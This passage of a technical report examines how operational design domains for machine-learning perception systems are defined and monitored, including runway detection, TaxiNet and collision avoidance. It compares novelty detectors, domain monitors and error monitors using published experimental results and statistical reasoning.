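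Hodge, Paterson and Habli accept that nobody can fully specify the data for such open settings or test them exhaustively. They report that engineers who find poorly covered areas sometimes narrow the domain rather than improve the coverage, which is a step towards defining the domain by the data.

### Does the training data come only from the domain?

In the factory, an engineer can discard recordings from any day when a lamp failed or the camera slipped, but some bad images may remain if nobody noticed the fault. The York review warns that detectors trained only on examples assumed to be familiar are sensitive to anomalies among those examples.

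Road data often come from wherever the recording cars happened to drive. Developers may also include out-of-domain images on purpose, because training on snow can make a network more robust even if the car is not approved to drive in snow. A novelty detector fitted to the same images would then classify snow as familiar.

EASA's guidance similarly allows the learned component's domain, in exceptional cases, to have a wider range for a parameter than the whole system's operational domain, to improve the model's performance. Suppose an aircraft system is approved for visibility of at least 5 kilometres, but engineers train its network on images taken in visibility as low as 3 kilometres. At 4 kilometres, the images would be familiar to the network even though the system was outside its approved conditions.

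Engineers could fit the novelty detector only to images from inside the domain. But to select those images, they would need a written list of the domain's conditions and a record of the conditions for each image. They would then lose much of the benefit of not having to write that list. They would also have to repeat the selection whenever the domain changed.

### Do out-of-domain situations look different?

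Every condition in the factory example is visible. A failed lamp, a different bottle or a displaced camera would change the image. But if the domain also required the bottles to be cooler than 40 °C, an ordinary camera could not detect a violation, and the factory would need a thermometer.

A road vehicle's domain usually includes several conditions that a camera image does not show, such as speed limits and map boundaries. Even visible differences can be hard for a detector to use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli describe a "feature gap", in which two objects differ greatly in meaning but have similar textures or shapes.

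Processing the image can also hide a difference. Cima and colleagues give the example of software that brightens a very dark image to a standard level. The brightened image may contain less information than a photograph taken in good light. A detector that measures brightness after this step could miss the darkness, so it should receive the original image.

### Is the detector accurate at the boundary?

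Factory engineers can test the detector by switching off the lamps one at a time, moving the camera slightly and putting the wrong bottles on the belt. They can then choose a threshold that catches these faults. The background barely changes, so even a small fault may stand out.

Sämann and Gross's results show how much harder this is on the road, even in a simulation. They scored the quality of each redrawn image in decibels, where a higher score means a closer match. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 and most of the others between 13 and 20, so an image that scored 19 could have come from either group.

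Averaging the scores over 50 images separated the two groups completely. At the dataset's rate of five images per second, collecting 50 images takes ten seconds, during which a car at 90 kilometres per hour travels 250 metres. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten the delay, though the similarity of closely spaced frames would limit the gain. The complete separation is also based on few independent examples, since 1,775 dawn images make only about 35 separate groups of 50.

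Most of these conditions were also far from any realistic boundary. If a domain permits rain up to 5 millimetres per hour, the monitor should raise an alarm at 5.1 but not at 4.9. According to the York review, detecting novel inputs that closely resemble familiar ones is an open challenge. Even a detector that could do this would need a threshold that matched 5 millimetres per hour, and engineers could set that threshold only by comparing the detector's scores with measured rainfall.

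## Could the domain be defined by the data, or by where the model works?

Engineers could also remove the difference between novelty detectors and domain monitors by redefining the domain. If the domain were the conditions that the training data cover, an accurate novelty detector for those conditions would also be a domain monitor. If it were the conditions in which the model works, one alarm could cover both leaving the domain and getting a wrong answer. Researchers have proposed versions of both ideas, partly because written domains have their own faults.

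### Conditions that a written domain leaves out

Kaakai and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe an example learned component that operates during take-off. Its domain has two parameters, altitude (from −1,300 to 15,000 feet) and speed (from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4). The Mach number is the aircraft's speed through the air divided by the local speed of sound.

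Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the component is meant to work on them, the limit is wrong, and the domain in actual use extends to about Mach 0.5. A domain monitor that applied the written limit correctly would then raise an alarm on a legitimate take-off. But the designers may have meant to exclude cargo aircraft, in which case the limit is right. We cannot tell from flight data whether the limit is right, because that depends on what the component is for.

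The opposite error is to include conditions in the domain that should be outside it. Kaakai and colleagues use *novelty*, in the same narrow sense as EASA, for data that meet every listed condition only because the designers overlooked a parameter. In their example, the missing parameter is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model responds as if the aircraft were flying more slowly.

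They illustrate this at 14,000 feet with a response suited to Mach 0.225 instead of Mach 0.3. Temperature alone could not realistically cause such a large difference, because the air would have to warm from the standard −13 °C at that altitude to about 190 °C. Air 30 °C warmer than standard would cause a smaller error of the same kind, lowering Mach 0.3 to about 0.28.

A case can be novel in this sense and still resemble the training data. Mach 0.28 at 14,000 feet could lie in the middle of the training data, so a novelty detector that received only speed and altitude would not flag it.

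Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitors may be unable to detect their kind of novelty during operation, since designers would have listed any parameter that a monitor could measure. This is less convincing for cameras, which record many things that designers might forget to list. Wildfire smoke, for example, would change the image even if no one had listed it. Kaakai and colleagues also accept that a monitor can sometimes detect the novelty if it pushes the model's output out of range. Otherwise, designers have to find the missing parameter through testing, a review of the domain or records from service.

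Data can also legitimately help set limits. In the take-off example, there are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train a model, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The component that contains the model keeps its lower limit of −1,300 feet and needs some other way to handle take-offs from below sea level.

### Finding the model's actual domain

Ryan and McDermid doubt that better lists would solve the problem. Engineers can build the parts of a conventional machine to work within a temperature range, and a thermometer shows when conditions leave that range. A human operator also understands the limits in roughly the same way as the designers. A neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions that people find difficult, such as fog and rain, are not necessarily the ones that cause it to fail.

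They cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The driving system repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian and lost information about the person's path. They think that tightening the written domain or adding more edge cases to the tests would cover a few more cases but could create false confidence.

Their alternative still starts with a written domain, which engineers use to design and train the model. They then examine the model to find its actual domain and look for gaps between the two. They retrain it only if a gap is dangerous and no other safeguard would deal with it more effectively.

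In the notation used earlier, the actual domain is roughly

*W* = {*w* : *h*(*w*) ∈ *M*},

the set of situations whose inputs fall within the model scope. The dangerous gaps are the situations in *D* but not in *W*. To use this for safety analysis, engineers have to describe *W* in terms such as "low sun ahead of the aircraft", whereas tests of the model only reveal which images it gets wrong.

There may be no short description of *W*. The runway detector was wrong on about one in five familiar images from inside the landing cone, and its error rate was nearly the same outside the cone. If its errors are scattered throughout the cone, no limits on distance and angle can separate *W* from the rest.

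Ryan and McDermid expect this translation to be difficult and say they are unsure whether the approach is feasible. Their short position paper includes no experiment. It makes a good case that a written domain is not evidence of performance, but does not show that engineers could produce a usable replacement.

### Building the domain from recorded data

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) construct the domain from records of operating conditions, such as altitudes and speeds. Their method is for systems whose conditions interact in ways that experts struggle to write down. It does not work on images directly.

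Let *q* be a list of measured conditions and *q*ᵢ one recorded example. The method gives *q* an *affinity* to that example:

*α*ᵢ(*q*) = exp(−½ (*q* − *q*ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (*q* − *q*ᵢ))

The exponent is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the affinity is 1 at the recorded example and falls towards 0 farther away. The matrix Σᵢ controls how quickly it falls. The overall affinity combines all the examples:

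*α*(*q*) = 1 − Π (1 − *α*ᵢ(*q*))

The conditions *q* are inside the domain if *α*(*q*) is at least a threshold *ζ*.

Suppose altitude is the only parameter and the records contain 30 and 34 metres. The default rule gives each record a width (standard deviation) of about 2 metres. At 32 metres, the affinity to each record is 0.61, so the overall affinity is 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. At 38 metres, the overall affinity is about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain includes 32 metres and excludes 38, although nobody has checked whether the model works at either altitude.

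The method narrows the influence of isolated records so that a single unusual flight does not add a large region to the domain. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some in-domain records and choose what share they will accept wrongly excluding, such as 10%. A future in-domain record then has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold, provided it comes from the same mix of conditions as the held-back records. This procedure does not limit how often out-of-domain records are wrongly accepted.

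### Examples from outside the domain

The records may also include examples that someone has marked as outside the domain. Christensen and colleagues call these "out-of-distribution" samples, which is another case of the two terms being merged. The algorithm handles them in four steps:

1. Calculate the overall affinity at every outside example.
2. Find the example with the highest affinity.
3. Shrink the influence of the in-domain record that contributes most to it.
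4. Repeat until the affinity at every outside example is no higher than a second limit, *ξ*, which is below *ζ*.

Christensen and colleagues proved that this process ends. They also tested it on artificial domains in 72 configurations, and it met the limit in all of them. After the adjustment, at most 5% of the previously accepted in-domain test points were rejected.

The limit holds only at the marked examples, so an unsafe region with no marked examples could remain inside the domain. Whoever marks them must also already know that those conditions are outside the domain, so the method still needs some of the expert judgement it was meant to reduce.

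### How well did the data-defined domain match a known one?

On simple artificial domains, the method followed curved boundaries much better than a *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data. For a banana-shaped domain, its overlap with the true region was 0.775, compared with 0.338 for the convex hull, on the same measure used for bounding boxes. It ranked points about as well as the best of several standard novelty detectors. Christensen and colleagues consider the method distinctive because it combines a region that does not depend on the order of the records with an affinity that is guaranteed to stay low at examples marked as outside.

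The result can depend heavily on the width setting when data are sparse. In a test with five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap was at most 0.03 with the default rule but reached 0.59 with another setting.

Christensen and colleagues then used recorded states from experimental versions of the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They knew each part's intended domain, so they could check the reconstruction on a million test states. Half were spread evenly over slightly enlarged parameter ranges, and half were close to recorded states. The table gives results for a false-exclusion budget of 10%.

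| | Vertical part | Horizontal part |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Accepted test states that were in the known domain | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Test states in the known domain that the method rejected | 41% | 54% |

The method rarely accepted a state from outside the known domain; the published figures imply a miss rate below 3% for both parts. But as a domain monitor, it would have had false-alarm rates of 41% and 54%. The 10% budget did not prevent this because it applies only to states like the recorded ones, and the records contain no states from large parts of the intended domain.

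In another test on the vertical part, Christensen and colleagues treated one region as forbidden. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of held-out points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2% without outside examples and 0.55% with them.

These results show that the method can trace the region its records occupy, but not that the region is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the domain will include unsafe conditions that appear in the in-domain records and exclude valid conditions that nobody recorded. They have not tested how wrong labels, or a change in conditions between development and operation, would affect the method. They recommend using it alongside expert knowledge, as one piece of evidence in a safety case.

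A domain defined by data also makes it harder to find gaps in the data. Stefani and colleagues, whose team includes all the same researchers, started with written limits for a vertical collision-avoidance system. They divided the domain into cells and removed about 60% of them as impossible or not relevant to safety. They then listed every remaining cell without recorded data, so that engineers could run new scenarios there. If the data defined the domain, those empty cells would mostly lie outside it, and the coverage check would find few of them.

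### Adding probabilities to a written domain

Wiesbrock (September 2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, works in the opposite direction, from a description of the domain to the data. An expert lists the things a system may encounter and their features, estimates how often each occurs, and describes dependencies, such as temperature depending on the season. An algorithm then combines this information into one probability model. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method for automatic trains.

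The purpose is to make test results representative. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test with 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while one with the numbers reversed gives 86%. If the ratio in actual use is four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is

(4/7) × 95% + (3/7) × 85% = 90.7%.

Testers can build this model without seeing the network or its training data, and a customer can use it as a requirements document. Developers can compare it with their training data to find conditions that are too rare or too common. Unlike Christensen's domain, the model can therefore show that the data are inadequate.

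However, someone has to estimate the probabilities, and mistakes in them will distort the test results. Like the parameter distributions in EASA's definition, the probabilities do little to help a monitor judge a single situation.

### Defining the domain by the safety of the system

*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) defines the domain as the conditions under which using the learned components does not endanger the system's safety. The paper's monitor learns these conditions from examples and predicts when the system is about to leave them.

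*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis (Cluitmans, 2025), restates the formal definition. A history of observations is in the domain if every run of the system that could have produced it will stay safe for the next *d* steps. If the same observations could come from either a safe situation or a dangerous one, they are outside the domain.

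This removes the earlier difficulty that a monitor may be unable to determine which side of the boundary it is on. The boundary now depends only on information available to the monitor, so a perfect monitor is possible in principle. However, the domain becomes smaller, because poor sensors leave more cases ambiguous.

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) shows how to learn such a monitor for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline. A controller uses the estimate to steer. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.

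The team ran 500 simulations with different times of day, weather and starting positions. They labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would mostly meet the requirement during a short period beginning five steps later. They then trained a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests, to predict the label from conditions a real aircraft could measure. They adjusted the training to favour false alarms over misses.

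The first tree used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms in clear weather between noon and 6 pm, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The team therefore used information about skid marks in a second tree. After ten steps on a stretch with skid marks, this tree switched to a controller that imitated a human pilot, and switched back once the aircraft had passed them.

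The skid marks are an example of what Kaakai and colleagues call novelty. A clear morning with skid marks met the conditions the first tree had learned to accept, but the aircraft was still in danger. Learning the limits from simulations did not prevent the error, because the tree could use only the conditions someone had given it.

Torfah and colleagues advise against relying on the camera image or the network's output when monitoring TaxiNet. Their monitor therefore tests the time and weather, as an ordinary domain monitor would, but it learns the limits instead of taking them from a specification.

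The resulting domain also differs from the model scope. A small patch of skid marks may cause a few wrong estimates, but the aircraft may soon recover, so the situation can be inside the domain even when the input is outside *M*. Replacing the controller could change the domain even if the network stayed the same, because a different controller could recover better or worse.

This definition addresses harm directly, and an engineer can read a small decision tree. Its statistical guarantee is that, with enough simulated data, the monitor will probably be correct on most runs of the kind the simulator produces. But the guarantee does not cover a real runway with features missing from the simulation. Torfah and colleagues also do not report false-alarm and miss rates for the TaxiNet monitors, which they illustrate with example runs.

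Cluitmans tested a variation of the method in three simulated scenarios with a moving car and a parked one. In simple scenarios, it prevented nearly all collisions and its alarm rate was stable. In more complex ones, the decision trees fitted their training examples too closely and raised alarms far more often than collisions would justify. Other kinds of classifier might do better, but they would probably be harder to inspect.

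### Making the detector fit the domain

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, keep the human-specified domain and require the novelty detector to respect it. Let *S* be the set of inputs on which the detector stays silent, *H* the inputs that the domain allows, and *C* the inputs on which the network is certain of its answer. They require

*S* ⊆ *H* and *S* ⊆ *C*.

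If the domain excludes snow, the detector must flag every snowy image, even if the training data contained snow. Engineers can test the two requirements separately. They also need evidence that the network's error rate on inputs in *S* is low enough.

The two requirements rule out misses but allow any number of false alarms. A detector that always raised an alarm would satisfy them, so engineers would also have to specify how often the system must be available.

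Cheng and colleagues suggest testing the first requirement with data collected, perhaps for a year, from cars whose owners use the same sensors for driver assistance. These cars would also travel outside the domain planned for automated driving. Any out-of-domain image that the detector accepted would be a counterexample. If it accepted none of 3,000 independent out-of-domain images, engineers could say with 95% confidence that its miss rate was below about 0.1%, but only for the mix of situations those cars encountered.

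Cheng and colleagues note that a standard detector is unlikely to distinguish Munich from other German cities. They therefore recommend defining the domain by features such as weather and the appearance of pedestrians. This would make the domain easier to analyse, but a service permitted to operate only in Munich would still need to check its position separately. Their paper, like Ryan and McDermid's, proposes a method without testing it.

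### What could someone check before deployment?

A regulator has to decide whether to approve a system, and an operator needs to know when it may be used. The proposals give them different things to inspect.

| Basis of the domain | What they could check | Would retraining the model change the domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Written conditions | The limits, the reasons for them and whether tests cover them; omissions are hard to spot | No |
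| The model's actual domain | Known gaps in one version of the model, if engineers can describe them | Yes |
| Recorded data | Whether the records reproduce the region, and whether given conditions fall inside it | Only if the records also change |
| Written conditions with probabilities | The limits and estimated frequencies, and whether test data match them | No |
| Safety of the whole system | The learned rules and the simulations behind them | It could |
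| Written conditions that the detector must respect | Whether the detector accepts known out-of-domain examples | No, but the detector may need new tests |

TaxiNet shows how retraining can move the domain's boundary. Engineers retrained the network on images from clear afternoons, and the shadow stopped causing failures. Under the safety-based definition, those afternoons could then enter the domain. This would help an airport, but its staff might need new operating rules after each update. Retraining could also make the network worse in other conditions, which would then leave the domain.

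Frequent changes of this kind conflict with established safety practice. *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* (2022) explains that a safety-critical system should change as little as possible, with clear records of each change. Machine-learning developers, however, accept frequent retraining, which leaves no record that directly supports verification. To address this problem, Ryan and McDermid recommend limiting how much each update alters the model's actual domain.

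Defining the domain by where the model works also weakens the main safety claim. "The model works throughout its domain" becomes true by definition, and the useful question is whether the domain is large enough. If a retrained network became worse on overcast mornings, it would fail its test under a fixed written domain, and the developer would have to improve it or request a narrower domain. If the domain were defined by the model, its boundary could move to exclude those mornings.

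Engineers can still use recorded data and learned safety limits to restrict when a model runs, while requiring a review before anyone expands the written domain. In the take-off example, the model doesn't run below sea level because it lacks data there, but the component's written domain still extends to −1,300 feet, so it is clear that those take-offs need another solution.

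## How do the monitors compare when they run on the same system?

Dario and colleagues ran a domain monitor, a novelty detector and an error monitor on their runway detector and scored all three with the same measures. On ordinary images, the domain monitor and the novelty detector were little better than random rejection at finding the network's mistakes. The error monitor did clearly better than chance, but it reacted only weakly to fog, blur and noise.

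### The domain and the training images

The four conditions of the written domain concern runway markings, the landing cone, the visibility of the runway, and daylight and weather. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) started from a simpler rule, that the system must permit a landing whenever the aircraft is in the cone. They added the single-runway condition because an object detector cannot choose between parallel runways without help. The domain therefore reflects the limits of the detector as well as the needs of a landing.

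Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) are inside the cone, which is surprisingly low for a dataset designed around it. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, generated approaches by adding normally distributed noise to the centre of each parameter's range. Such noise has no hard limits, so some values fall outside the range, and an image is outside the cone if any one of six parameters is out of range. If the parameters varied independently and each was out of range 7% of the time, only 0.93⁶, or 65%, of the images would be inside. This probably explains much of the shortfall.

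Suppose Dario and colleagues had kept the other 4,344 images, which came from outside the cone, and set the novelty detector to flag at most 4% of the images it was fitted to, or 488 images. Even if every flagged image had come from outside the cone, the detector would have accepted the other 3,856 out-of-cone images (89%) as ordinary. A more sophisticated detector with the same 4% limit would have had the same problem.

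### The three monitors

The domain monitor checks only the landing cone. It read the aircraft's position and attitude from the records used to generate the images, so these values had none of the errors of real satellite and inertial sensors. The records did not include weather, so the monitor could not check the fourth condition.

The novelty detector uses the four image statistics described earlier. Both of these monitors run before the network does.

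The error monitor runs afterwards. To build it, the team recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output for each correct detection on the training images. They sorted these lists of values into groups and noted each value's minimum and maximum within each group. The monitor raises an alarm if the values behind a new detection fall outside the limits of every group.

The team left out incorrect training detections on the advice of Guérin and colleagues, who had tried this with a similar monitor for image classifiers. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were correct.

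### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The three measures come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their general form, they compare how safely a system behaves, and how much of its mission it completes, with and without the monitor. Dario and colleagues simplify them by treating each image separately. Each measure is then a share of all test images:

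- *Safety gain* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor stays silent.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate.

These measures are poorly suited to a domain monitor. Guerin and colleagues define them as averages over the operational design domain, where a perfect domain monitor never raises an alarm, so its safety gain and availability cost would both be zero. The runway test set also includes images from outside the cone, which the domain monitor should reject, but these correct alarms still added to its availability cost whenever the network was right.

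### Results on ordinary images

On the main test set, the 2,212 synthetic images introduced earlier, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Novelty | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Domain and novelty | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
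| Domain and error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Novelty and error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The three individual monitors have almost equal safety gains, but they rejected very different numbers of images. The percentages in the next table were calculated for this report from the original paper's published figures. For example, the domain monitor rejected 0.046 + 0.159 = 20.5% of the images, and the network was wrong on 0.046 / 0.205 = 22% of those.

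| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Network wrong on rejected images | Network wrong on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Domain | 20.5% | 23% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 19.1% | 20% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Error | 10.6% | 20% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Domain and novelty | 34.9% | 37% | 21% | 19.5% |
| Domain and error | 27.7% | 37% | 27% | 17.6% |
| Novelty and error | 27.3% | 35% | 26% | 18.0% |
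| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% | 17.7% |

The network erred on about 20% of all images, so it would also have erred on about 20% of the images rejected by a monitor that chose at random. The domain monitor and the novelty detector did only slightly better. The domain monitor rejected about 453 images, and the network was wrong on 102 of them, compared with about 92 expected from random rejection. The novelty detector rejected 91 images on which the network was wrong, compared with an expected 85. Differences this small could easily be chance. The error monitor rejected about 234 images, and the network was wrong on 88 of them, compared with an expected 47. That difference is very unlikely to be chance.

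All three monitors together rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Without the novelty detector, the domain and error monitors lowered it to 17.6% while rejecting only 28% of the images.

The monitors react to different images, but this is weak evidence that each detects a different cause of error. Dario and colleagues point out that the combined safety gain (0.097) is close to the sum of the individual gains (0.127), and they take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. However, monitors that raised alarms at random would also seldom reject the same images. If the three monitors had caught errors independently, at their individual rates of 23%, 20% and 20%, they would together have caught 51%, slightly more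 than they did.

The team concludes that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems. The domain monitor's poor result may not apply to larger departures from the domain. In the DLR drone test, where some flights were far outside the limits, the detector did much worse outside its domain than inside it.

### The novelty detector scored as a domain monitor

The same figures show how the novelty detector would have performed as a monitor of the landing cone. The images rejected by both the domain monitor and the novelty detector made up 4.7% of the total (20.5% + 19.1% − 34.9%).

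Because the position records were exact, the 20.5% of images that the domain monitor rejected were the ones from outside the cone. The novelty detector flagged 23% of these (4.7 / 20.5) and 18% of the images from inside (14.4 / 79.5). As a monitor of the cone, it would have had a miss rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. These rates add up to 0.95, compared with 1 for a monitor that is switched off.

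The team fitted this detector only to images from inside the cone, so out-of-domain training images cannot explain the misses. A more likely reason is that moving slightly outside the cone hardly changes an image's brightness, colour or texture. A detector with richer features might do better.

The false-alarm rate is also surprisingly high. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cutoff for each statistic, which would exclude at most about 4% of the training images. If they used that cutoff, the detector flagged in-cone test images more than four times as often as training images. The 22 training runways may be too few to represent how much runways and their surroundings vary in appearance.

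### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, the team made 15 altered copies of the test set, using five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The next table, also calculated from their figures, gives the results for small, medium and large corruption in each cell.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Rejected by novelty detector | Rejected by error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28%, 45%, 61% | 81%, 98%, 100% | 15%, 22%, 30% |
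| Defocus blur | 25%, 42%, 62% | 34%, 100%, 100% | 14%, 21%, 28% |
| Fog | 24%, 26%, 29% | 40%, 79%, 95% | 13%, 14%, 17% |
| Frosted blur | 27%, 39%, 41% | 20%, 19%, 72% | 14%, 17%, 19% |
| Gaussian noise | 32%, 60%, 82% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 15%, 18%, 13% |

The written domain excludes fog, so every foggy image was out of domain. The domain monitor could not detect this because it had no weather data and the fog left the aircraft's recorded position unchanged. The novelty detector rejected 40% of the images in light fog and 95% in heavy fog. The error monitor's rejection rate rose only slightly, from 11% on the original images to 17% in heavy fog.

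The novelty detector's availability cost was high at all three fog levels (0.311, 0.587 and 0.666). Even in heavy fog, the network was right on 71% of the images, and the detector rejected almost all of those. It was therefore far too cautious as a check on the network's output. But if its purpose was to enforce the written domain, those alarms were correct, because the aircraft should not have been using the network in fog.

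Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare, but their rarity doesn't reduce the alarms on ordinary images. If one image in a hundred had heavy noise and the rest were like the original test set, the detector would reject about 20% of all images, and only one in twenty of the rejected images would be noisy.

The detector also missed medium frosted blur, which nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 39%. It rejected 19% of the blurred images, the same share as in the original test set. This blur imitates frosted glass mainly by moving pixels to nearby positions, so it may leave the four statistics almost unchanged.

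Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, but the error monitor caught only 6% of those errors. This is probably because the monitor examines the values behind each box the network draws, so it has nothing to examine if noise prevents the network from finding the runway.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues had already shown that a monitor can be excellent at detecting novel images and still miss a classifier's errors. They trained classifiers on three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each dataset with nine sets of novel images. Three sets contained objects from other classes, three had altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained *adversarial attacks*, small changes calculated to make a network fail. They used two network designs, for a total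 of 54 tests.

The team knew which images were novel, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector. In the tests with new classes, it missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the novel images were altered or attacked. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

The 7% depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a test has 10,000 familiar images, on which a classifier is right 93.7% of the time, and 10,000 images from new classes, on which it is always wrong. The classifier makes 630 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. If one image in a hundred came from a new class, a test of 10,000 images would include 100 errors on new classes and about 624 on familiar ones. The detector would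 then catch 14% of the errors.

Monitors' scores for detecting novel images were also a poor guide to which monitor would catch the most errors. In a comparison of six real monitors, Outside-the-Box, which uses limits on a network's internal values, caught the largest share of errors but not of novel images. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend scoring monitors on how well they detect the network's errors. This is right for an error monitor, but it does not show whether a vehicle is inside its approved domain.

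### From single images to a whole journey

Scores for single images also don't always show what happens to the vehicle. Guerin and colleagues tested this with 53 runs in a driving simulator. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and an emergency brake relied on a YOLOv5 network to detect the pedestrian. The team altered the images in 12 ways, including adding smoke, rain and sun flare. A monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if a detection appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

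| Scoring method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and stopped time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Frame by frame, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors with few false alarms. But it prevented only half the accidents, and it reduced availability by 80% because one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The accident figures are based on only about eight accidents (15% of 53 runs).

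A landing system that abandoned the approach at the first alarm would have a similar problem. The error monitor rejected 10.6% of the ordinary runway images. If alarms on successive images were independent, the chance of no alarm in 20 images would be 0.894²⁰, or about 11%. Real alarms tend to cluster, so the chance would be higher, but an approach also contains far more than 20 images. A system could wait for several alarms in a row, but it would then respond more slowly.

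False alarms can even reduce safety. In another of the team's experiments, a monitor checked landing zones chosen by a drone in an emergency. If the monitor rejected a good zone, the drone could have no better option than to switch off its motors and parachute down from where it was.

### A test with four separate samples

A fair comparison needs images from all four combinations of domain and novelty, with separate scores for each. The table gives the correct response for each monitor.

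| Situation and input | Domain monitor | Novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain, familiar | Silent | Silent |
| In-domain, novel | Silent | Alarm |
| Out-of-domain, familiar | Alarm | Silent |
| Out-of-domain, novel | Alarm | Alarm |

The correct response for an error monitor depends on whether the network's output is right, so testers would also record that for each image. To find out whether a novelty detector can replace a domain monitor, they would score the detector against the responses that are correct for a domain monitor.

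Combining the samples can hide a failure on one of them. The novelty detector flagged 23% of the 453 runway images from outside the cone and 95% of the 2,212 images in heavy fog. If a tester pooled the two groups, the detector would appear to detect 83% of out-of-domain images, mostly because there are far more foggy images.

Testers also need to decide which images are novel without using the detector under test, since otherwise its classifications would be correct by definition. One way is to control how they produce the images. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) provides software that can render the same aircraft position with five tools, including Google Earth Studio and two flight simulators. A network trained only on images from one of the simulators, X-Plane, did poorly on images from the other four tools, so changing the tool can change the input substantially.

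Testers could fit the network and novelty detector to images rendered with one tool from positions inside the cone. They could then use that tool and a second one to render new positions inside and outside the cone, covering all four combinations of tool and position. They would have to generate the outside positions themselves, because the published dataset only includes positions within the domain's ranges. Some of these should be close to the boundary, so that changing the position does not also make the images novel.

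A change of rendering tool is only one kind of novelty. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a monitor on every threat identified in a safety analysis, because it may handle some threats much better than others. The runway results support this, since the same novelty detector rejected every image with medium defocus blur but only 19% of those with medium frosted blur.

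Testers also need to decide in advance how to score correct boxes around runways outside the domain, because otherwise two testers could reach opposite conclusions about which network is better. Bougacha and colleagues separately scored runways inside the domain and those just outside it, where some measurement exceeded its normal range but stayed within twice the limit. A network trained to find only in-domain runways also found 4,632 of the 8,178 just outside. Another network, trained on both kinds, found 7,808, but its average precision on in-domain runways was lower (0.870 compared with 0.967) because the scoring counted its correct boxes around the other runways as mistakes.

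### How many situations each sample needs

Suppose a monitor has a miss rate of *p*. The probability that it makes no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence. For small *p*, the solution is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule also gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 independent situations without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 0.1%. It applies equally to false alarms in the cells where the monitor should stay silent, so the four cells need about 12,000 situations in total. A single miss would raise the requirement for its cell to about 4,700. If all four limits must hold together with 95%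 confidence, each cell needs about 4,400 situations even with no mistakes.

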